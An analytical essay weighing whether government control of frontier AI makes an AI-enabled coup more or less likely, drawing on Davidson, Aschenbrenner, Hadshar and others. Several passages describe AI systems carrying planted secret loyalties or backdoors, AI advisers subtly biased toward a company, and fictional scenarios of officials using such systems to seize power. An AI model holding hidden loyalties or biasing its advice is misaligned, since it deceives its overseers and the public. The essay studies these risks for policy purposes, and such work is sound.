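# Whether state control of AGI raises or lowers the risk of an illegitimate seizure of power

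## What counts as a seizure of power, and what state control of AI can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human experts at nearly all cognitive work. A handful of private companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI at a given time. Some researchers worry that whoever directs such systems could use them to take over a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems AGI may bring, lists "human takeover" by the people who control superintelligent AI alongside the better-known danger that AI itself escapes control. Those people might run a company or a government. State control moves frontier AI from company insiders to officials who already command soldiers and police. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a takeover more or less likely, and they use "coup" and "state control" to mean quite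 different things.

### Coup, executive coup and backsliding

An illegitimate seizure of power means gaining control of a state by breaking or undermining the rules on who governs and within what limits. Winning an election does not count, even if the winner then governs badly.

The most familiar form is the coup. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines it as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Niger had a successful coup in 2023, which brought General Abdourahamane Tchiani's junta to power. In August 2026 the junta faced what looks like a coup attempt. Soldiers fought loyalist troops around the capital's airport and the presidential district, and *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling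 junta* (Asadu, 2026) reports that the loyalists beat them back with Russian help. Asadu calls it a mutiny, while *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) treats it as an apparent bid for power. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, which it was depends on whether the soldiers challenged the ruler or only their officers.

In an executive coup, someone already in office removes the limits on their own power. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes an elected leader who suspends the constitution outright and takes all power at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 such events worldwide between 1950 and 2022. It distinguishes them from slower methods by their suddenness, their illegality and the leader's direct part in them.

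Backsliding is a slower method, in which an elected leader removes checks one at a time, often by legal steps, and can claim a mandate for each. Bermeo calls this "executive aggrandizement" and uses "backsliding" for a wider family that includes coups. Her main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

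Reasonable people will disagree about the step at which a process like Turkey's becomes a seizure of power. Backsliding can also be reversed. Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in 2026, although Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, thinks that undoing his changes will be harder than beating him was. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, sees the new government making energetic progress with occasional stumbles. The question also arises in the United States, the country that leads in AI. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes events there as the most rapid executive aggrandizement in modern history, while judging elections largely unaffected so far.

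These definitions affect what we can learn from the past. Powell and Thyne removed 52 executive coups from their list of candidates because the leader was acting on his own behalf. They also require the plotters to come from inside the state, which sensibly distinguishes coups from revolutions and foreign invasions. But their data would then exclude an AI company's chief who overthrew a government with the company's own machines, so their count of past coups provides little evidence about that danger.

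### Why AI changes the problem

All of these methods have needed other people's cooperation. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win support across the military. Sometimes others only had to stay out of the way. Sixty soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, but the rest of the army could have stopped them, and a plotter had to take that into account.

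*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that capable AI removes a ruler's dependence on other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems and robots can do those jobs, a ruler can replace the people who might refuse, and strikes and civil disobedience lose their force. After a successful takeover, the new ruler could even replace his own allies with AI, whereas past dictators have always needed some human allies.

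They back this with a rough calculation. On one forecast, the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million high-end chips by 2030, which together perform about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. Dividing the chips' total by the brain estimates gives the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers, assuming that AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does. Even the low end would amount to the work of about five million people, because an AI system can run all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as long as the average American employee works.

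AI that does only desk work cannot take power by force, so the most dramatic version of the argument depends on robots that can replace soldiers and on armies buying them in quantity. Davidson and colleagues accept that armies will be cautious, but they expect rivalry between states to make them less so. They also note that a plotter would need only part of the force if the rest did not intervene. Backsliding requires much less. Governments hold many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully against opponents.

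Davidson and colleagues trace the danger to three conditions, and much of the later argument about state control depends on which of those conditions it makes worse.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce is openly built to obey one person or a small group. Suppose an army under threat of war rushes to buy robots, and the makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Nobody has to be planning a coup for this to happen. The head of state can press for obedient machines simply because he is the commander-in-chief, and it is hard to write rules that would make a machine refuse all the orders it should refuse and no others.

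A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or body it is supposed to work for. The head of a company might have the AI systems that do its research build loyalty to him into the next generation, which would do the same to its successors, until the army bought one of these systems. A secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests flexibly, as a human spy does, unlike a system with a "backdoor", which changes its behaviour only on a few rare inputs. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover. They expect it to become harder to detect, especially where the developer has much better AI than its auditors, but they do not claim to know that hiding a loyalty will stay easier than detecting one.

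Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. For example, if only one system can break into military networks, a president might cite national security to limit its use to himself and a few officials. Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, exclusive access is dangerous even if the government and the army have hardly adopted AI. AI advice on strategy, propaganda and gaps in the constitution would greatly help a plotter whose opponents have nothing comparable.

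The conditions also reinforce each other. A company chief whose research staff consists of AI systems openly loyal to him can easily use them to plant secret loyalties, because no human employees are left to notice.

### Who the usurper might be

A company chief directly controls how engineers build and train the AI but has no lawful claim on armed force, so his most natural route to seizing power is to make the AI secretly loyal to him. A head of state lacks that direct control, but he already commands the army and can openly demand AI that is loyal to him.

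The head of a state AI project is easier to overlook. Davidson and colleagues describe a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, whom the US government appoints to run a single national program. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, plants secret loyalties in the military's machines and finally has robots surround the White House. Although he holds a public post, he has nearly everything that makes a company chief dangerous, since state control changes who runs an AI project but still leaves someone in charge of it.

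A security agency would bring secrecy and data. Another Turkish law, for example, allowed the intelligence service to collect documents and data from any entity without a judge's permission. AI could read all of that material, of which human analysts could read only a fraction. A faction of officers might need very little AI of its own. In another hypothetical case, a few officers with clearance for the best hacking tools break into the AI adviser that most of the military relies on and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and is already over.

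These stories show that a route is conceivable, but not how often anyone would take it. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders want to seize power. They think a usurper would most plausibly start out wanting something much more modest.

### The ladder of state control

State control is government power to decide how frontier AI is built and used. It comes in degrees, roughly in this order:

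1. Purchase contracts. The state buys AI and attaches conditions, as any large customer can. The developer can attach conditions too, or decline to sell.
2. Reporting duties. Developers must tell the state what their systems can do and how they are using their computing power. The state gains knowledge but no veto.
3. Licensing. Developers need permission to train or release a system, and the state can refuse it.
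4. Equity stakes. The state owns shares. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds.
5. Compelled supply. The state orders a company to provide AI, or to serve the government before other customers. In the United States the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president put some government orders first.
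6. A public-private consortium. Companies pool staff and computing power in a joint program that the state helps to direct.
7. Nationalization. The state owns and runs the developers.

The order is only approximate, and equity fits it worst. A 5 percent stake without voting rights may bring a government money but very little influence, while a government that accounts for a third of a company's sales can get much of what it wants without owning any shares. However, Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, regards the US government's recent shareholdings in private companies as bids for control rather than rescues like past bailouts.

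A more serious gap is that the ladder measures how much power the state has but not who in the state holds it. A licence from an independent commission, with appeal to the courts, differs from one that the president can withdraw at will. Who holds the power may well matter more to the risk of a seizure than how much power the state has.

Favouring some state control is therefore compatible with fearing more of it. Davidson and colleagues want governments to oversee frontier developers more closely and to write safeguards against coups into procurement and law. They also advise governments to avoid a central project, a single program that does all of a country's frontier AI development, unless it proves necessary to reduce other risks.

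### Ownership and the number of projects

That advice concerns how many projects there are. People often confuse this with who owns them, but the two can vary separately.

| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | One company outruns its rivals and keeps the lead, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues take seriously | The American frontier in 2026, where Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others compete |
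| State ownership | A "Manhattan Project" for AI, modelled on the wartime program that built the atomic bomb | Rival state laboratories, as Los Alamos and Livermore have been in the design of US nuclear weapons |

By 2024, a US congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, but a program with that name could rely largely on contracts with private companies. It would then fall between the rows of the table, as a consortium does.

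Some familiar objections to nationalization are objections to having only one project. Davidson and colleagues worry that a sole project would leave nobody outside it with the expertise to audit its systems, and that the government and the army would depend on a single supplier. Both worries apply equally to a private monopoly, which could arise without state help if costs rise or if one company gains a lead in automated research that rivals cannot close.

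Nationalization does not have to reduce the number of projects either. A government could take over three companies and keep three laboratories running, each with its own staff and director. But it could not easily keep them independent of one another, because all three directors would answer to the same president. It is harder than the table suggests to tell whether several state projects would check each other as several companies might.

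In December 2026 the United States stood mainly on the lower rungs of state control, and partly on the equity rung. Private owners still controlled the frontier developers, and the government dealt with them largely as a customer. But by Klaassen's count in November, the government held stakes in 40 companies elsewhere in the economy. Ownership of AI companies had also entered mainstream politics. President Trump was open to partial public ownership in June, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). By July the prospect of a government stake in OpenAI was serious enough for the Council on Foreign Relations to publish *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

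## The case that state control lowers the risk

The best-known argument for a government AI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript published on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter 2024). Its chapter *IV. The Project* argues that the state should control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on keeping control of AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI treated that as a leak (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis). He then started an investment fund for AGI, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

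### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner expects the United States to have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks a joint venture is more likely than literal nationalization, with the leading developers merging more or less voluntarily and the Defense Department dealing with them much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. On the ladder of state control, this is a public-private consortium, and because the developers merge, it is also a central project. The government would keep control of military uses, but companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

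Most of his reasons concern Chinese spies and accidents. His argument about who might seize power takes up only a few paragraphs, and it comes down to four premises:

1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military weapon.
2. If private companies develop it, an unelected chief executive will command that weapon and could use it to overthrow the government.
3. Democracies put their most powerful weapons under elected governments, through a single lawful chain of command.
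4. The institutions that restrain governments have held for centuries, whereas the special governance of AI companies failed its first test.

He concludes that the state is the safer holder.

The military premise matters most, because without it there would be no reason to treat AI companies differently from others. Aschenbrenner says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry. But he expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. The new threats he lists include swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could use them. He therefore classes AGI with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet, although he accepts that both nuclear technology and AI have peaceful uses.

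Aschenbrenner argues that a company chief who wanted to overthrow the government would not need his employees' cooperation, since AI would already have replaced most of them. He also thinks AI companies' internal controls are so weak that an employee could go rogue without anyone noticing. The state project he proposes would vet its researchers, watch them constantly and keep them in a secure building. These measures are meant to keep out spies, but they should also make it harder for a researcher to plant a secret loyalty in an AI, though they would do less to stop whoever is in charge of the vetting.

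The third premise is partly a claim about history. Aschenbrenner considers it a great achievement of civilization that governments came to have the biggest guns, because people could then settle their disputes in court instead of fighting. On the same principle, the US government lets private companies make components for nuclear weapons but never lets them possess an assembled one. Aschenbrenner admits that his own plan leaves an unusual amount in private hands by that standard.

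He calls the fourth premise "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted long-lasting institutions over newly designed ones. The old institutions include constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, while the new ones include nonprofit boards with power over a company. He does not name the test that the new institutions failed, but he presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

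Pluralists, who want to keep power spread among many holders, object that several competing companies could check one another and the government, and that a merger would end those checks. Aschenbrenner answers that the US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country, or seize power, if it wanted to. Law and the officers' own commitments hold it back, and nobody proposes giving companies their own nuclear arsenals to restrain it. He sees no reason to handle superintelligence differently.

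He also doubts that the pluralist's alternative is available. He expects two or three leading developers rather than a large community, because computing clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and companies now keep their key methods secret. He thinks releasing the models openly would give them to China and to terrorists.

This reply is a good argument against private armies, but less clearly one against pluralism in general. A company can check a government without weapons of its own, by declining a contract or by having the expertise to inspect a rival's system for hidden loyalties.

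The government could instead leave the companies separate and license them. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation of this kind could work if AI develops slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials must make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. Rules that take years to write would be useless then, so he wants someone in command. He is asking for the concentrated authority that a country gives its leaders in wartime, which goes further than a general preference for public oversight.

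### What he concedes

Aschenbrenner is frank about the weak points of his plan. Neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. He does not want to repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials. He expects Congress to be involved anyway, because the project would need trillions of dollars. Senate confirmation would offer some protection against an official like Davidson and colleagues' fictional Nathan Reeves, but only if senators could spot such a person in advance.

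Aschenbrenner wants allied democracies to take part too, partly to help check how the United States uses its power. His model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Each promised not to use it against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. An ally with a similar veto over superintelligence would be a check from outside the American government. But the Quebec Agreement's promise was about using a bomb abroad, and he does not explain how Britain or Japan would stop an American president from using AI at home.

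His largest concession, made in a heading, is that the project is inevitable but "whether it's good is not". He is not confident that a government project would be competent, and he says hardly anyone has worked out how its checks and balances would operate or what a sane chain of command would look like. That is a serious gap, since his argument depends on such a chain of command. He answers that he is mainly predicting that the state will step in, whether or not anyone thinks it should, and that people can still influence how early it does so and within what limits. He would rather it started early, because a government that steps in at the last moment will have no time to build safeguards.

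He also says that we will need the government "regardless of the Administration". He gives no separate argument for this, but it follows from the Burkean premise. If institutions provide the restraint, it should not matter very much who the president is. This claim is also demanding, because the restraints then have to hold against a president who is trying to break them.

Others have since called for a national project, though mostly for different reasons. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project, but warns that setting one up would not be easy. It focuses on espionage, and says China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. Someone could support a national project for these reasons without believing it would prevent a coup. Even Altman, who would lose power under such a plan, said in 2026 that it might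 be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

### The left-wing case for public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has spent much of his career criticizing the American security state, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs cannot be trusted to hold. People outside the companies cannot see what happens inside them, so when a company's researchers say that AI may kill everyone, the public cannot tell whether they are describing a real danger or helping to inflate the share price. Ackerman thinks they could be doing both, and that either would be a reason to take the companies away from their owners.

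Ackerman opens his column by saying that Anthropic wants to let an AI model kill or seriously injure up to fifty people, which is unfair to the bill. According to Politico's account, quoted in Merchant (2026), *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. This threshold limits one government power and gives nobody permission to kill. Merchant still calls the bill a self-serving joke, and the complaint that a company is drafting the law that will govern it does not depend on Ackerman's reading of the bill.

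Ackerman had set out the reasoning more fully around Thanksgiving 2025, in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He argues that if AI is as vital to national security as its owners claim when they seek public money, it is too important for a handful of billionaires to control, and that only the state has power on the same scale as theirs. He also wants socialists to redefine national security as the defence of democracy, because democracy is the only nonviolent way for ordinary people to protect their freedom from a small and very rich class. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026), he called the issue a question of sovereignty. Some readers had thought he was proposing a bailout, and one had told him how much France paid the owners of the industries it nationalized in the 1980s. He replied that the AI companies' owners should get nothing.

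Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act and is open about its limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry. A year later Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the Act lapse. But a president can still declare a resource scarce or essential on his own authority and put the government first in line for it. If the AI companies ran out of money, the government could then set contract prices so low that they came close to confiscation, or take the companies into receivership. Ackerman would like the courts to discard the steel ruling, if necessary under the threat of a president adding new judges.

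Aschenbrenner's and Ackerman's arguments for state control conflict on this point. Aschenbrenner trusts the state because courts can restrain it. Ackerman would weaken one of the main rulings that restrain a president from taking over private industry, and the next president would inherit whatever power that created. Ackerman concedes that his plan currently has little political support.

Other writers on the left put more weight on who made AI than on who might misuse it. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argues that companies built AI from the collective work of humanity, so the public should own it. He supports Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to give the public half ownership of the large developers. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, proposes turning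 the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

But some socialists disagree. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a technology designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, whoever owns it. Public ownership also does not guarantee public control. The public cannot run a laboratory directly, so some official has to, and establishing who deserves to own AI does not settle who that official should be or who could remove them.

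### The narrower view

Many people who would reject both a Manhattan Project and expropriation still think that companies should not decide alone who gets dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release and shared it with about fifty companies. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) accepts that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly but objects to a private company making such decisions unilaterally. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told Fortune (2026) that it made no sense for private individuals to decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure. An article in Just Security points out that the next company might make a worse choice. Under existing rules, companies must reduce cybersecurity risks but can judge for themselves how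 much reduction is enough.

Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, agrees that private companies should not decide unilaterally how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security. But he thinks the White House handled the matter badly when it asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. The White House had no specific legal authority to block a model and had stated no threshold for doing so. He warns Trump's supporters that they would like such discretion much less under a Democratic president.

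Hashim's position leads to licensing under a published law, which would involve far less state control than a central project and would limit the president as well as the company. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI is less worried about the state's present shortcomings. He told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that a referee must be separate from the players, and that government should therefore have authority over AI even if it is not yet very capable. His comparison fits a government that only regulates AI much better than it fits Aschenbrenner's project, in which the government would also build AI.

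### Which premises evidence can test

These writers mix claims about what would happen with claims about who has a right to decide, and only the first kind can show that state control makes a seizure less likely.

| Premise | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will be a decisive weapon | Fact | What AI adds to armed force, and how much of that a company could use without an army |
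| A company chief could overthrow the government | Fact | Whether staff, boards or the government could stop him in time |
| Elected governments should command the most powerful weapons | Legitimacy | Mostly argument, though the history of nuclear command shows whether the practice works |
| Courts, laws and officers restrain governments | Fact | Past coups and executive coups, the US government's conduct towards AI companies in 2026, and the reach of courts and Congress into secret programs |
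| AI companies cannot govern themselves | Fact | The OpenAI board crisis and how other companies' safeguards perform under pressure |
| The public should own what its work made possible | Legitimacy | No evidence about coups bears on it |
| Companies should not decide alone who gets dangerous capabilities | Legitimacy | Mostly argument, though officials' record in making the same decisions shows whether they would do better |

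The claims about legitimacy still matter, because a seizure of power is by definition a breach of the rules about who governs. A company chief who used superintelligence to dictate to the president would be seizing power, while an elected president who controlled it under a law passed by Congress would not. But leaders who hold power lawfully can still exceed it, as Fujimori's executive coup showed. Anyone who argues that state control is safer because it is legitimate must therefore also argue that courts, laws and officers will restrain the government. The success of the whole case seems to me most likely to depend on that claim.

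The centuries of evidence for that claim come from states where people carried out the orders. Aschenbrenner himself expects AI to replace a company's staff so thoroughly that its chief could attempt a coup without their help. If AI replaces soldiers and civil servants to the same extent, the long record of officers refusing illegal orders would be much less useful for predicting what comes next. The most direct test of whether the claim still holds is therefore whether armies and agencies keep people, or machines that refuse illegal orders, in the positions where refusal has mattered.

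## The case that state control raises the risk

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depends on courts, laws and officers restraining whoever runs it. His opponents doubt those restraints would survive the project. They argue that merging the AI developers would remove many of the people best placed to notice a seizure of power, just when AI was replacing the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse to help with one.

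Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made a careful version of this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. Both later worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*. They call the 2024 piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

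### How one project would concentrate power

A sole project would have more resources than any one of several competing projects. Its lack of western rivals matters just as much, because rival developers have the expertise to find wrongdoing in one another's systems and gain by exposing it. Competition also gives each developer a reason to show that its AI serves society at large and is not biased towards its maker. A government inspector could do some of this work, but probably only with staff and AI comparable to the project's own.

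If there were only one AGI project, everyone outside it would also have worse AI. Companies sell their best systems early and cheaply because a rival will do so if they don't. A sole project would not have that incentive. Hadshar and Davidson think this would significantly disempower the rest of the world. An opposition party or a newspaper has some chance of working out what the president is doing if its AI is almost as good as his, and a much smaller chance if it isn't.

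Finally, the project would become more closely integrated with the government. Hadshar and Davidson expect the two to work closely together however many projects there are. But the president and his officials have limited time, so they can integrate more closely with each project if there are fewer of them. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government, which might have checked each other, would become less independent.

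Some advocates of a merger concede part of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that could eventually absorb the remaining developers. It accepts that going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" would concentrate power further, but points out that power is already heavily concentrated. If one company were going to dominate anyway, a government merger would indeed add much less to the danger.

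Unlike Aschenbrenner, Hadshar and Davidson don't think one project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government will certainly want to be involved for military reasons, but it can do that through defence contracts.

The designers of a central project could try to restore some of the lost competition by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. They could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules weaker than real competition because they are easier to reverse. A company that stops selling its best systems loses customers to its rivals, whereas a central project that stopped sharing them would only be breaking a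 rule, which it might by then be powerful enough to ignore. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to solving this. Aschenbrenner would answer that courts and officers enforce the rules, so the two sides disagree about whether anyone could still enforce a rule against the project once it had succeeded.

They conclude, with great uncertainty, that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. That judgement covers more than coups, since they also weigh competition with China, theft and the loss of control over AI. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about power and still favour a merger. They are more definite about power alone, and think one project would probably concentrate it further, perhaps slightly and perhaps massively, depending on the design. They also allow that someone may yet find safeguards that work, or that the realistic alternative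 may be several badly regulated companies. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

### From concentrated power to a coup

By April 2025 the argument had become more specific. Davidson and colleagues say that a central project would raise the risk of a coup in three ways:

- Nobody outside would know enough to audit it for secret loyalties. It could audit itself, but AI systems would carry out the audit, and they might have the same hidden loyalty.
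- Exclusive access would become easier. Fewer independent developers would have frontier systems of their own, and the remaining project would have no competitor pushing it to share.
- The government and the army would depend on one supplier. A secret loyalty or a security flaw in its AI would then be present in every system they used, including weapons.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview, Davidson also said that the head of an AI company has exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially in AI development to get it. A central project is such an intervention, and national security gives a head of state a respectable reason for it.

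The US government already has a mild form of early access. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a recent executive order gives some agencies privileged use of frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A month's lead is modest now, but Davidson has estimated a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, the first four months will bring three years of progress at recent rates. A one-month lead would then amount to about nine months of progress at those rates.

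Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger with two stories in which different people capture a state project. In one, the government appoints Nathan Reeves to lead a national program called Project Prometheus. Reeves does not start out planning a coup, but he fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Rigorous security tests miss this loyalty because no outside organization has AI good enough to find it. Reeves seizes power when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, and the generals cannot override the army's robots.

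In the other story the usurper is the head of state. Citing national security, he moves all frontier AI development into a new agency and keeps for himself a huge AI workforce skilled in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides with finely targeted messages. He uses AI to watch the population and to help him prosecute opponents selectively. His AI then carries out a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, which investigators attribute to a foreign power. He declares an emergency, and by the time he dissolves the legislature nobody can stop him.

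The executive coup needs no robot soldiers or secret loyalty, so it depends on fewer technical advances than the Reeves story. Most of it looks like the backsliding that countries have already gone through, only faster. But it assumes that AI can win landslides. Davidson told AXRP that studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, but he expected AI to get good at long-range political planning later, because it is hard to train an AI on whether a political plan worked.

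He also thinks a president has a large advantage in being able to demand loyalty openly. A new test might expose a company chief's planted loyalty years later, whereas a president can claim a legitimate reason for each step. A central project would therefore put the technology within reach of the person who least needs to hide how he uses it. Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". It covers companies and the government together, so we can't use it to estimate how much state control would change the risk.

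In the same interview he conceded that a very well-designed central project could bring the risk below today's level, because so little now constrains AI companies, or a president who demands systems without guardrails. He still thinks that several regulated projects would be safer. He therefore objects to the kind of central project a government is likely to get. As Forethought points out, officials would probably design it in response to a crisis and would favour whatever plan already existed.

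### The constitutional argument

Aschenbrenner argues that the state must control superintelligence because it will be a decisive weapon. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the same premise, without defending it, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by considering what the weapon would mean inside the country that built it. If an AI can defeat the armed forces of a great power, it also gives the few people who control it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which makes a successful coup far more likely. Whether those people run a company, run a government project, or belong to the national security establishment, democracy would survive only through their goodwill and competence.

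The constitutional part of the argument starts from the republican tradition behind liberal democracy, which limits power so that it serves the public. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could effectively limit superintelligence. At the least, they think, it would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles takes time and public debate, but a government racing China would have to build quickly and in secret.

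An army is made up of many people who can refuse to take part in a coup, while a superintelligence might have only a handful of operators. This difference weakens the reply Aschenbrenner would presumably make, that the US military could already seize power but does not. It also makes the constitutional argument depend heavily on exclusive access. If Congress and several military commands had comparable systems of their own, no small group would have the advantage that Katzke and Futerman describe.

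Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt that a state would be a safe holder of superintelligence, but none to think a company would be safer. They want states to agree not to race to superintelligence at all, and a company that built it would worry them for the same reasons.

### Politicization and cronyism

Classical liberals object even to forms of state control much weaker than a central project. In June 2026 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against both outright nationalization and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Much of his case concerns innovation, but some of it concerns the abuse of power. Once officials help decide which companies deserve support and which uses of AI are acceptable, companies have a strong reason to please them. He cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which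 found that state-owned firms remain vulnerable to being used for patronage, political finance and personal enrichment.

Thierer's most concrete example is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He worries that officials with similar influence over an AI company would use it to change what the company's models tell people. He thinks the government already treats broadcasters this way, and points to Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war.

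Thierer's argument is mainly about backsliding, since favours for loyal companies and pressure on the media can help leaders who dismantle checks gradually. Keeping a steel plant open is far from a coup, and he does not claim otherwise. His argument requires much less speculation than the others because it applies even to today's AI and to a government that owns only a few shares.

One of his examples, though, shows companies using the state, so it counts against licensing as much as against ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices, had come to protect the airlines. Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter put in charge of the board, decided that this capture was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help consumers.

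An AI company could do the same on a much larger scale. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a hypothetical Project Fortress, in which the US government puts all AI development under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. The leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. The AI advisers are subtly biased towards Apex, but less advanced models cannot detect the bias. A council set up to control AI thus gives company insiders public authority they did not have before.

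### If the state ran several projects

Much of this case is against having only one project, whoever owns it. The three effects that Davidson and colleagues describe all come from the lack of a second project. Ownership still matters to them, and they advise any government that does centralize to prefer a public-private partnership to nationalization. But a government could create a sole project without nationalizing any company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how monopolizing the necessary computing power could effectively ban frontier training anywhere else.

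Suppose the United States took over three developers and kept them separate. This would help a good deal against someone like Reeves, because the other two laboratories would have the people and the AI to examine his systems, and the army could buy from all three. He would have to deceive competitors who would be glad to expose him.

It would help much less against an executive coup, because all three directors would still answer to the president. Unless the law protected them, he could replace any director who refused to build AI that put his orders first. The laboratories' ability to detect secret loyalties would be of little use if he openly demanded the AI's loyalty.

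Other parts of the case still hold. State laboratories would compete for budgets and prestige more than for customers, so the public might still get worse AI than competing companies would sell it. Three laboratories would offer at least as many chances for patronage as one. AI revenue could also make the government less dependent on its citizens. Davidson and colleagues compare it to oil revenue, which often makes rulers less accountable because they do not rely on ordinary taxpayers. They are discussing taxes on AI companies, so the problem could also arise under private ownership, but a state that owned the laboratories could collect all of the profits.

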